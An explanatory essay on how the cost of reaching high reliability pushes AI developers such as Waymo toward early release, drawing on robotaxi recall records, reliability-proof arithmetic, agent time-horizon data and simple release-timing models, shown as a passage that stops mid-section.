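# How the cost of closing the last reliability gap pressures developers to ship

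## What the last reliability gap is and why waiting costs money

An AI system often works most of the time long before it works almost always. Closing that gap can take engineers years, while the developer pays salaries and computing bills and sells little. That cost may push developers to release systems too early, and the pressure may depend on who is paying.

Driverless taxis illustrate the problem. Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel in 15 American cities. In September 2026 it reported 270 million driverless miles, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Yet the cars still sometimes need human help. In December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000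 dead lights that day. But a car occasionally sends a request to a human for confirmation before it moves, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars added to the jams, and Waymo paused the service. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. One person for every 43 cars is enough only if nearly all the cars can drive without help nearly all the time, but a finished system would need no remote staff at all.

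### Reliability and nines

Reliability is how often a system does what its use requires, measured over some unit such as a trip, a mile, a scan or an answer. The *last reliability gap* is the difference between how often a system works now and how often it must work for its intended use. The gap can be measured in *nines*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 90% to 99% success or from 99% to 99.9%. If a system fails at rate *f* and the highest acceptable rate is *g*, it is log₁₀(*f*/*g*) nines short. For example, a system that fails once in 50 uses but may fail only once in 50,000 is three nines short.

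A small failure rate can still mean many failures. At 400,000 rides a week, a fleet that got 99% of rides right would fail on 4,000 of them, and one that got 99.99% right would fail on 40. (These rates are illustrations, not Waymo's.) If the rate stays the same, failures increase with the number of rides. Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and at that size a fleet that got 99.99% right would fail on 100. A fleet that grows tenfold has to cut its failure rate by a factor of ten to keep its weekly failures from rising.

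How many nines of reliability a system needs depends on its use. A program that suggests the next phrase of an email can be wrong once in a hundred times, because the writer sees the bad phrase and deletes it. When software drives a car at freeway speed, nobody has time to correct its mistakes. A tumour that software misses on a scan may go unnoticed for a year. The expected harm per use is roughly the failure rate, times the chance that nobody catches the failure in time, times the damage an uncaught failure causes. The gap therefore depends on both the system and its use, so a developer can close it by improving the system or by selling it for a less demanding use.

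A good average can hide failures at simple tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of general-purpose AI "jagged" because leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. Waymo's cars have a far better crash record than human drivers, but they have also driven past stopped school buses, which most learner drivers know not to do. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the crash record is itself limited, because the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads and catastrophic crashes are so rare that even a very large mileage contains few of them.

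### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a small company called Osier makes software that reads chest X-rays. (The company and its figures are invented.) Investors have put in $60 million, of which $24 million is left. The software reads 99% of scans correctly, but hospitals need 99.9%. The engineers think reaching that level will take nine months, though they wouldn't be surprised if it took fifteen.

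Osier's *burn rate*, the cash it uses each month, is $2 million, so its *runway*, the time it can last at that rate, is twelve months. Of the $2 million, $1.2 million pays for testing and engineering that would end on release, $0.3 million for rent and administration, and $0.5 million for computers reserved at a data centre under a long contract. The data-centre bill is a *fixed obligation*, which Osier owes whether or not it releases anything.

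If Osier released today, it would read 100,000 scans a month at $10 each, for $1 million in revenue. Its managers estimate that each month of delay also loses them $0.3 million of future business to a rival. A developer's *waiting cost* is the sum of its continued spending, forgone revenue and future business lost to rivals for each month it delays release. For Osier, that is $1.2 million plus $1 million plus $0.3 million, or $2.5 million a month.

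That sum excludes the data-centre contract, which Osier pays either way, but the contract does shorten the runway. Without it, Osier would burn $1.5 million a month and last sixteen months, long enough to survive even the engineers' bad case, but with it the money runs out three months short. The $36 million already spent is a *sunk cost*, money that no later decision can recover, and it ought to have no bearing on the release date, though managers may not be able to ignore it.

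*Patient capital* is funding from backers who can wait many years for a return and do not withdraw at the first delay. Waiting would still cost Osier $2.5 million a month, but the company could afford it. It could then survive taking fifteen months to add a nine of reliability, though that would be a disappointment. Without patient backers, taking that long would end the company, and its managers would probably see this coming by month six.

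If Osier releases its software now, its costs fall to $0.8 million a month against $1 million of revenue, so it stops losing money immediately, but the software misreads 1,000 scans a month. Waiting nine months costs $22.5 million and prevents 9,000 misreadings by the software, at $2,500 each. The true benefit is smaller, because the radiologists who read those scans instead also make mistakes. Whether the wait is worth the money depends on what a misreading does to a patient. But Osier pays the whole $22.5 million, while it bears the harm to patients only through lawsuits and lost contracts. This mismatch, more than the size of the waiting cost, makes the worry about early release reasonable.

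### The claim and its rivals

The claim under examination has three links:

1. The last gap is expensive. Closing it takes long enough, and costs enough, to matter to the developer's finances.
2. The expense creates pressure. Somebody with power over the release (a founder, an investor, a lender) feels the waiting cost and wants it to stop.
3. The pressure changes release decisions. The developer ships sooner, or with less testing, than it would have done with more money.

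Closing the last reliability gap may not be expensive, and even if it is, the expense may not push a developer to ship too early. A rich parent company might absorb it, or managers under heavy pressure might cut staff or sell the company and still refuse to ship. "Too early" can mean earlier than the developer would have chosen if waiting were free, or earlier than was good for the people exposed. The two are easy to confuse, but financial pressure can hasten a release that harms nobody, and a developer with no money worries can release something dangerous.

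Competition is another possible cause of early releases. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) described how Waymo grew slowly for years, then expanded faster as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox stepped up their own efforts. Competition overlaps with financial pressure, since losing ground to rivals is part of the cost of waiting, but a company with unlimited funds can also rush to beat its rivals. Separating the two causes would require comparing rich and poor developers that face the same rivals.

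Another reason to ship early is belief in the product. Managers who think their cars prevent 95% of serious crashes can sincerely see delay as the more dangerous choice. Weak regulation is a third reason, because without a required standard each developer sets its own, however much money it has. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies, found no federal standards for the remote staff who help the cars, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often those staff step in. Regulators also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

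A company may also ship too early through honest error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, where seven did so in one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving, rewrote the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways two days later. The simplest reading is that Waymo's engineers wrongly thought they had fixed the fault. But the return took about five weeks, in a year of hurried expansion. The public record doesn't rule out that a less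 hurried company would have tested for longer, so the facts fit both explanations, as often happens with single cases.

Some people object more directly that release is how developers close the gap. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) maintains that there is "no substitute" for miles with no human in the car, because supervisors and simulations smooth over the situations a system has to learn. Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, but if the view is right, a developer that waits in the laboratory pays the waiting cost and gains less reliability than the simple picture of Osier suggests.

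### Ways to sell an unfinished system

Developers also have several ways to limit a release and still earn revenue before the gap closes. Osier could sell to one hospital, or sell only for scans that a radiologist will read anyway. Each option leaves different people to deal with the remaining failures.

A developer can narrow where the system operates. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 on residential streets in the Phoenix suburbs, which the newsletter Understanding AI described in 2024 as the easiest environment the company could find. After problems on freeways in November 2026, Waymo withdrew from them in every market but kept driving in the cities. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that freeway tests will continue with a trained specialist in the car. The developer bears much of the cost of narrowing the service, in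 trips it cannot sell. Failures where the service still runs continue to affect riders and other people in the street. Some hazards, such as floods, also change location, which makes them much harder to exclude from a map than freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026.

A developer can keep a person in the vehicle or working remotely to help when the software fails. Waymo's remote agents offer advice that the car's software may reject, while Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The developer pays staff to deal with ordinary failures, but the public bears the consequences when there are more failures than the staff can handle, as in the San Francisco blackout, or when the human is wrong. Federal investigators found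 that one Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

Labeling a product as needing supervision is cheaper than making it reliable. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, points out that the drivers remain legally responsible while their cars supply Tesla's training data. "Not medical advice" under a chatbot's answer works the same way, because the reader must check the answer and suffers if the checking fails. But people stop checking. In a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Waymo says it gave up driver assistance in 2013 because users grew too comfortable too quickly, and that a better system would only make them trust it more. If so, a "supervised" label protects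 least in the last stretch of the gap, when failures are so rare that the supervisor has stopped looking for them.

Limiting who gets access is a gentler approach. Waymo typically opens a city to its employees, then to people on an interest list, then to everyone. In Houston, the middle stage lasted from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders. Unlike those riders, the pedestrians and other drivers around them did not choose to take part.

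Finally, a developer can repair the system after release. Waymo owns its cars, so the June construction-zone fix reached the whole driverless fleet in two weeks, and Waymo didn't have to write to any owners. Such cheap repairs make it less expensive for a developer to release a flawed system, but whoever encounters the flaw first bears the consequences. The repair may also fail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every affected Waymo had received new software to stop it from setting off again while a school bus still had its lights on or stop arm out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked because, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the software was in place.

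In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) reported in October that Tesla might deliver its Cybercab to buyers by the end of the year, before they could use it. The idle cars wouldn't crash into anyone, but their buyers would take on part of the cost of waiting.

All this makes financial pressure harder to detect. It can lead a developer to widen the service area, assign fewer remote staff per car or soften a warning, even if the launch isn't too early.

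### What the evidence can show about cause

The ideal way to learn whether money changed Osier's release date would be to compare Osier with an identical copy that had another $50 million in the bank. No such copy exists, and each kind of evidence makes up for its absence in a different way.

Engineering measurements can establish how much it costs to add another nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), but not how that cost affects developers. Economic models show what a calculating developer would do under stated assumptions, so they can prove that pressure could change a decision, not that it did. Experiments come closest to showing whether pressure changes decisions, because the researcher assigns it at random, but the subjects usually play for small stakes and don't run companies. Statistical studies of other industries cover real companies and real injuries. However,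 firms short of cash tend to differ from rich ones in other ways, such as having older equipment or weaker managers, so the best studies look for money troubles that came from outside the firm. Case histories can give the order of events and sometimes the motives people admitted to, without a comparison to show what would have happened otherwise. Funding terms and charters record who has the power to force or forbid a release, but not whether anyone would forbid one with three months of runway left.

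## How much it costs to make a system reliable and to prove it

Making software more reliable and proving that it is more reliable are separate costs. Osier's engineers could reach 99.9% on chest X-rays next month and not know it. Only the cost of proof can be calculated from a firm formula, though people who talk about the "exponential" cost of reliability often confuse the two.

### The march of nines

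The best-known claim about the effort needed to improve reliability comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reliability is a "march of nines" and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy had taken a faultless ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and thought the product was close. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines (he wasn't sure which), and more remained.

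If Karpathy is right, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes no more work than going from 90% to 99%. Progress is then slow and expensive, but the effort doesn't grow exponentially. The Technium's *The March of Nines* calls this equal-work rule "workplace folklore" and reports a rival belief among some technologists that each nine takes ten times the effort of the one before. Four nines would take 4 units of effort under the equal-work rule and 1,111 under the tenfold rule. An older forum post, *Humans are very reliable agents*, also put each nine at "another unit of engineering effort". Neither source gives data, so both rules are folklore, though the equal-work rule at least comes from someone who did the work. Settling the matter would require comparing a developer's spending with its failure rate across several nines, and no developer appears to have published those figures.

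Engineers of military hardware, cars and aircraft use reliability-growth models to predict how the failure rate falls as testing continues. In the common Crow-AMSAA model, the failure rate after *t* miles of testing and repair is *αt*^(−*β*), where *α* reflects how bad the system was at the start and *β* how fast it improves. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, therefore takes 10^(1/*β*) times as many total miles. That is 100 times as many if *β* is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times as many if *β* is 0.3.

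Perrone, who runs a robotics company, chose those two exponents as illustrations in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024). Even with the better exponent, a car in his example needs 4 trillion test miles to get down to one death per 100 million miles. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record. Its cars now have about one crash involving serious injury or death per 100 million miles, after a few hundred million driverless miles and some billions of simulated ones. The shape of the model may be right, but those exponents are not a sound basis for a budget.

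Experienced people may disagree about the cost of a nine because finding faults gets about ten times more expensive with each nine, while fixing them may not. Suppose each nine requires engineers to find and fix a hundred faults. Fixing them may take about the same work every time, but finding them takes more and more driving. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has a hundred failures in about 100,000 miles, while one that fails once in a million miles takes about 100 million.

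A growing fleet can hide how much more mileage each nine takes. If total mileage doubles every year and *β* is 0.5, every nine takes the same time, between six and seven years. A manager who tracked only the time would see equal steps, as Karpathy did, even though each step took a hundred times the mileage of the one before.

Public data aren't enough to tell which of these accounts is right. California requires companies to report disengagements, the moments when a test car's software fails or its safety driver takes over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) found about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles at Waymo and Cruise over two years, 0.2 at Pony AI and 0.6 at Zoox. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that extrapolating from such figures helps a company plan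 its testing but cannot support a safety claim. One difficulty is that safety drivers trust better software more, so they may fail to take over when they should. A company can also find ways to lower its reported figure without making its cars safer.

Patel also objected to Karpathy that driving may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. Much of the decade went on basic perception and common sense, and today's general models already have much of both, so applying them to a new use might be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalise so well. He also thought that the danger of mistakes, which slowed progress on driving, applies to serious software too, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal records.

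### The arithmetic of proof

The cost of proof needs no folklore. Suppose a system fails with probability *f* on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *f* would manage it only 5% of the time:

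(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small.

To prove an error rate of one in 1,000, Osier needs 3,000 scans read without a mistake. One more nine takes 30,000 scans, and another takes 300,000. If a panel of radiologists charges $50 a scan (an invented figure) to establish the right answer, the bill rises from $150,000 to $1.5 million and then to $15 million. The cost of proof grows tenfold with each nine, even if Karpathy is right that the engineering costs the same each time. A developer that keeps adding nines will therefore eventually spend more on testing than on engineering.

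*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

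That figure is the minimum, since it assumes the cars kill nobody during testing. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a tester would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference, or 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they were only 5% safer, the figure would be 215 billion.

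| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

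A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing the minimum test. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times safer than a human driver, which is more than one extra nine of reliability. A car with a smaller safety margin could pass a longer test that tolerates a few failures, so developers can trade engineering costs against testing costs, but they can't avoid both.

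Showing that a system is bad costs much less than proving that it is reliable, so a developer that ships a very poor system can't blame the cost of testing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers, a gap of three nines. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked. The tests put nobody on a public road at risk.

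Waymo's 270 million driverless miles almost exactly match the figure in the first cell of the table. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and on that measure its cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It takes far fewer miles to detect a gap that wide than to detect a 20% improvement. The RAND figures are correct, but they made the proof look harder than it was for a car so much better than human drivers.

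But Waymo got most of this evidence by carrying passengers. RAND's imaginary hundred cars earned nothing for twelve and a half years. At the same speed and hours, a fleet the size of Waymo's would cover the distance in five months, but few investors would pay for 3,000 cars that sell no rides. The strongest proof therefore tends to arrive after release. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this and suggested pilot programmes, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers. (Whether society should wait for proof at all is the subject of a later RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*.)

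Evidence of reliability can also become outdated. The formula assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update their software constantly. If a car kills someone in testing, the redesign that follows may make the earlier miles useless as evidence. Strictly, developers would have to start counting miles again after every major update. None of them could afford that, so they all rely to some extent on evidence about older versions.

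### What cheaper evidence can save

Developers can prove reliability sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones. According to the table, a developer can show a human-level crash rate in 1.6 million miles, about 1/170 of the miles needed for deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used less severe crashes to evaluate Waymo and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

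The shortcut works only if minor and fatal crashes fall by similar proportions. Waymo's crashes with any injury fell by 82%, while serious ones fell by 95%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end ones fell by only 48%. In this case, the minor crashes understated the improvement. They would dangerously overstate it for a system that was excellent at avoiding scrapes but occasionally drove at full speed into something it failed to recognise.

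Simulation further reduces the miles that must be driven on roads. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads. The simulated total exceeds RAND's 8.8 billion, but a simulated mile counts as evidence about deaths only if the simulator produces deadly situations as often as real streets do, and checking that takes road miles. Simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. Liu and colleagues' tests, for instance, revealed unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about.

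Engineers can also use a car's design as evidence that it is safe. The car may have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that part by conventional methods even if they can't verify the learned software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how such evidence changes the number of test miles needed. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method assumes the worst about the other 10%, that the car is just barely worse than a human. The odds that the car is safer therefore start at 9 to 1 and must roughly double to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. That takes 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to improve 171-fold, which takes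 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million.

So a good safety argument can cut the cost of proof by three quarters. By the same arithmetic, engineers who begin 95% confident need no road miles at all, and the proof then depends on where their confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults. A company six months from running out of money may be tempted to accept weaker grounds for confidence. Waymo sets out the evidence that a version is ready in a document called a safety case before release, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. That seems the right order, but outsiders can check the crash statistics far more easily than they can check the company's judgement.

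### Agents that work in many steps

Software agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a chain of actions, become less reliable as the chain gets longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any failure ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37%. To keep the same success rate on a job ten times longer, developers must cut the failure rate per step about tenfold, for example by raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

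In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel translates this into interruptions for an office that runs ten ten-step jobs a day. At 99% reliability per step, something breaks about once a day, and at 99.99%, about once every three months. The formula overstates the failure rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. It also assumes that steps fail independently, and Mungel warns that shared faults, such as a broken login, will cause most failures unless engineers address them.

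The *constant-hazard model* extends the idea from steps to time by assuming that an agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in every minute's worth of work. If *h* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting this to 99% gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about *h*/69. An agent that completes half of all tasks that take a working week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of about 3.5 minutes.

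METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures *h* directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. For GPT-5, in 2025, that was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*. Constant hazard predicts 44 minutes, so GPT-5's reliability dropped to 80% on shorter tasks than predicted. The gap later widened. An early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14 and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, where constant hazard predicts more than four and a half.

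One seventieth may be too generous. But extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives about half a minute for GPT-5 and nine seconds for Opus 4.6, which is hard to believe of a stronger model that finishes half of its day-long tasks. Fithian (2026) partly explains this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so in that range a small difference in success rate turns into a large difference in minutes. Estimates for long tasks are no more certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

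METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because proving one would take so many tasks. Showing 99% reliability at a single task length takes about 300 tasks without a failure, more than Fithian had across all lengths. The tasks would also have to be very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

Even so, the horizons are growing quickly. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing it, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Under constant hazard, cutting failures on a fixed task tenfold requires a horizon ten times longer, which takes 3.3 doublings, or one year. Each nine of reliability would then take the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's march of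 nines, but much less time than at Tesla. The doubling rate looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the analysis in several ways, and the rate changed by less than 10%. The assumption that high-reliability horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizon is weaker. METR expects them to, but a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to move together, have diverged.

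Succeeding "half the time" can also mean succeeding reliably on some tasks and failing reliably on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That looks more like a system that can do some jobs and can't do others than one with a steady risk of failure per minute. This helps a developer willing to sell the system only for the jobs it can do, but it is hard to know which those are. METR normally runs each task six times, and six successes out of six show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent succeeds more than 61% of the time on that task.

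Consistency is worth measuring separately from the average success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of jobs on a single try. The first always fails on the same tenth of the jobs, while the second has a 10% chance of failing each time it tries any job. If each agent tries every job six times, the first succeeds every time on 90% of the jobs and the second on only about 53%. A developer that can identify the jobs the first agent fails can sell it now for the rest. The second agent needs more engineering, or a person checking all its work, before it is ready for any of the jobs.

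## Models of when a developer should release

A developer deciding how long to keep improving its system can add the cost of waiting to the cost of failures after release. The best release date minimizes the sum.

### A simple release model

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *r*₀ of its uses today, and its engineers cut that fraction tenfold every *τ* months, as in Karpathy's march of nines. If the developer waits *T* months, the failure rate at release will be *r*₀ × 10^(−*T*/*τ*). Waiting costs *w* a month. After release, customers use the system *V* times a month for *L* months. Each failure does harm worth *H*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost contracts. Its total cost is

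*C*(*T*) = *wT* + *sHVLr*₀ × 10^(−*T*/*τ*)

The waiting term grows by the same amount every month. The harm term shrinks fast at first and then slowly, because each nine removes nine tenths of whatever harm is left. Another month is worthwhile as long as it removes more than *w* of harm, so the developer should stop when the monthly reduction has fallen to *w*:

(ln 10 / *τ*) × *sHVLr*₀ × 10^(−*T*/*τ*) = *w*

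Solving for *T* gives the best delay:

*T* = *τ* log₁₀( ln(10) *sHVLr*₀ / (*wτ*) )

If the fraction inside the logarithm is below 1, *T* is negative and the developer should release at once.

In an invented example, a system fails once in 1,000 uses and gains a nine every 12 months. Waiting costs $5 million a month, each failure does $100,000 of harm, and customers will use the system a million times a month for 24 months. The developer bears all the harm. If released today, the system would fail 24,000 times and do $2.4 billion of harm. The fraction comes to 92.1, so the best delay is about 23.6 months. Waiting that long costs $118 million and reduces the failure rate to one in 92,000 uses, or about 260 failures over the system's life.

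| Change to the example | Best delay | Failure rate at release | Failures over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 months | 1 in 92,000 | 260 |
| Waiting costs twice as much | 20.0 months | 1 in 46,000 | 520 |
| Waiting costs ten times as much | 11.6 months | 1 in 9,200 | 2,600 |
| Developer bears a tenth of the harm | 11.6 months | 1 in 9,200 | 2,600 |
| Developer bears a hundredth of the harm | none | 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 |
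| Each nine takes 24 months | 39.9 months | 1 in 46,000 | 520 |

Raising the waiting cost tenfold, or cutting the developer's share of the harm to a tenth, brings release forward by 12 months and lowers reliability at release by exactly one nine. Doubling the waiting cost doubles the failures but brings release forward by less than four months, so an outsider who tracked only release dates might hardly notice the pressure.

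If each additional nine of reliability takes twice as long to achieve, the developer waits 16 months longer to release and the system still fails twice as often. A last gap that is slower to close therefore produces a worse product, even when nobody panics.

The starting failure rate affects how long the developer waits but not the failure rate at release, which is *wτ* / (ln(10) *sHVL*). A developer that begins with a worse system should take longer and release at the same failure rate.

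The formula does not include money already spent. If past spending does lead developers to release sooner, it must do so through something the formula omits, such as managers' reluctance to write off a loss or debts from that spending. The formula also assumes that the developer can obtain the $118 million, and it ignores debt and limited liability, both of which can change the answer.

### Too early for the developer or for everyone else

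The same formula gives the best date for society, with two changes. Society bears all the harm, so *s* is 1, and its cost of delay differs from the developer's. Society's cost excludes business the developer loses to a rival, because the rival gains it, but includes whatever the product is worth to customers beyond the price they pay.

Comparing the two versions shows that the developer releases too early if *w*/*s* is greater than society's monthly cost of delay, and too late if it is smaller. In the example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm behaves as if waiting cost $50 million a month. If society loses $5 million a month, early release saves $60 million in waiting costs but causes $235 million of extra harm, of which the developer pays about $23 million. But if each month of delay deprives customers of $80 million in benefits, the same developer releases too late.

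*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), a well-known model of software bugs, studies a firm that can release a buggy program and repair it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, so the firm has a reason to release early and repair the program once it has a larger market. Even so, the monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

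One explanation is that a monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies than would be best for society. It therefore has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patches, and it collects only part of the value that early use creates. A maker of physical goods, which has to repair each copy separately, would release with even fewer bugs and spend less on support afterwards.

Competition brings the release date forward. In an earlier version with two firms, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) found that the firm offering customers more value always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs than the monopolist's, but it spends more on patching. Customers benefit from some of this speed-up because the monopolist releases too late.

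The result is a useful reminder that releasing buggy software is not always a mistake, but it applies poorly to driverless cars. A bug in an office program mostly affects the person who bought it, who can demand a lower price or refuse the next version, and this keeps *s* fairly high. A pedestrian has no such bargaining power over the company whose car hits them, and fixing the software afterwards does not undo the injury.

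### When the system improves through use

In the models so far, the system stops improving on the day of release. In practice, developers keep improving it, and customers report faults that testing missed. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) includes these reports in a model of when to release software and what to charge for it.

Suppose that in the worked example the failure rate goes on falling tenfold every 12 months after release. Customers then experience as many failures in 24 months as they would have had in about 5 months at the original rate. The best delay drops from 23.6 months to 15.6. If use doubles the pace, so that each nine takes six months once the system is out, it drops to 12. (Keeping the engineers on also means that release saves less money. That would lengthen the wait somewhat, but the example leaves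 *w* alone.)

In the extreme case, the developer can no longer improve the system through laboratory work, and it improves only in use. Waiting then costs $5 million a month without making the system any better. The developer can either release now or give up, and if it releases, it still has to choose how many people to expose to the system.

Finding faults through customers' use can be cheaper than finding them in the laboratory, even for a developer that pays for all the harm. Suppose again that each nine requires engineers to find and fix a hundred faults, and that each fault shows up as one failure. At $100,000 a failure, the hundred failures cost $10 million, while waiting twelve months costs $60 million. Proving reliability is also faster after release. Showing that the system fails less than once in 92,000 uses takes about 276,000 uses without a failure, which customers would supply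 in eight days at a million uses a month. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, made the same point about cars and called widespread deployment "the true test". A fleet of 10,000 could drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation in six weeks.

This is a strong argument for an early release, but only a small one. At one failure in 1,000, a full launch would produce 1,000 failures in the first month, most of them before anyone had fixed anything. A pilot with about 33,000 uses a month would produce the hundred failures over three months, slowly enough for the engineers to keep up. After each added nine of reliability, the developer needs ten times as many uses to see the next hundred failures, so it can expand the service tenfold without increasing the monthly harm. A company short of cash has a reason to skip this schedule, because a pilot brings in only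 about a thirtieth of the revenue of a full launch.

The argument also depends on how much each failure costs. If it is more than $600,000, a hundred failures cost more than waiting a year. When a failure can kill someone, developers need to learn from near misses, simulation and cars with safety drivers, even if they learn more slowly that way.

### The case that waiting costs lives

Developers of driverless cars have a stronger reason to hurry, because human drivers also kill people. More than 37,000 people died in crashes on American roads in 2016. Mark Rosekind, then the chief federal road-safety regulator, asked that year how many lives might be lost by waiting.

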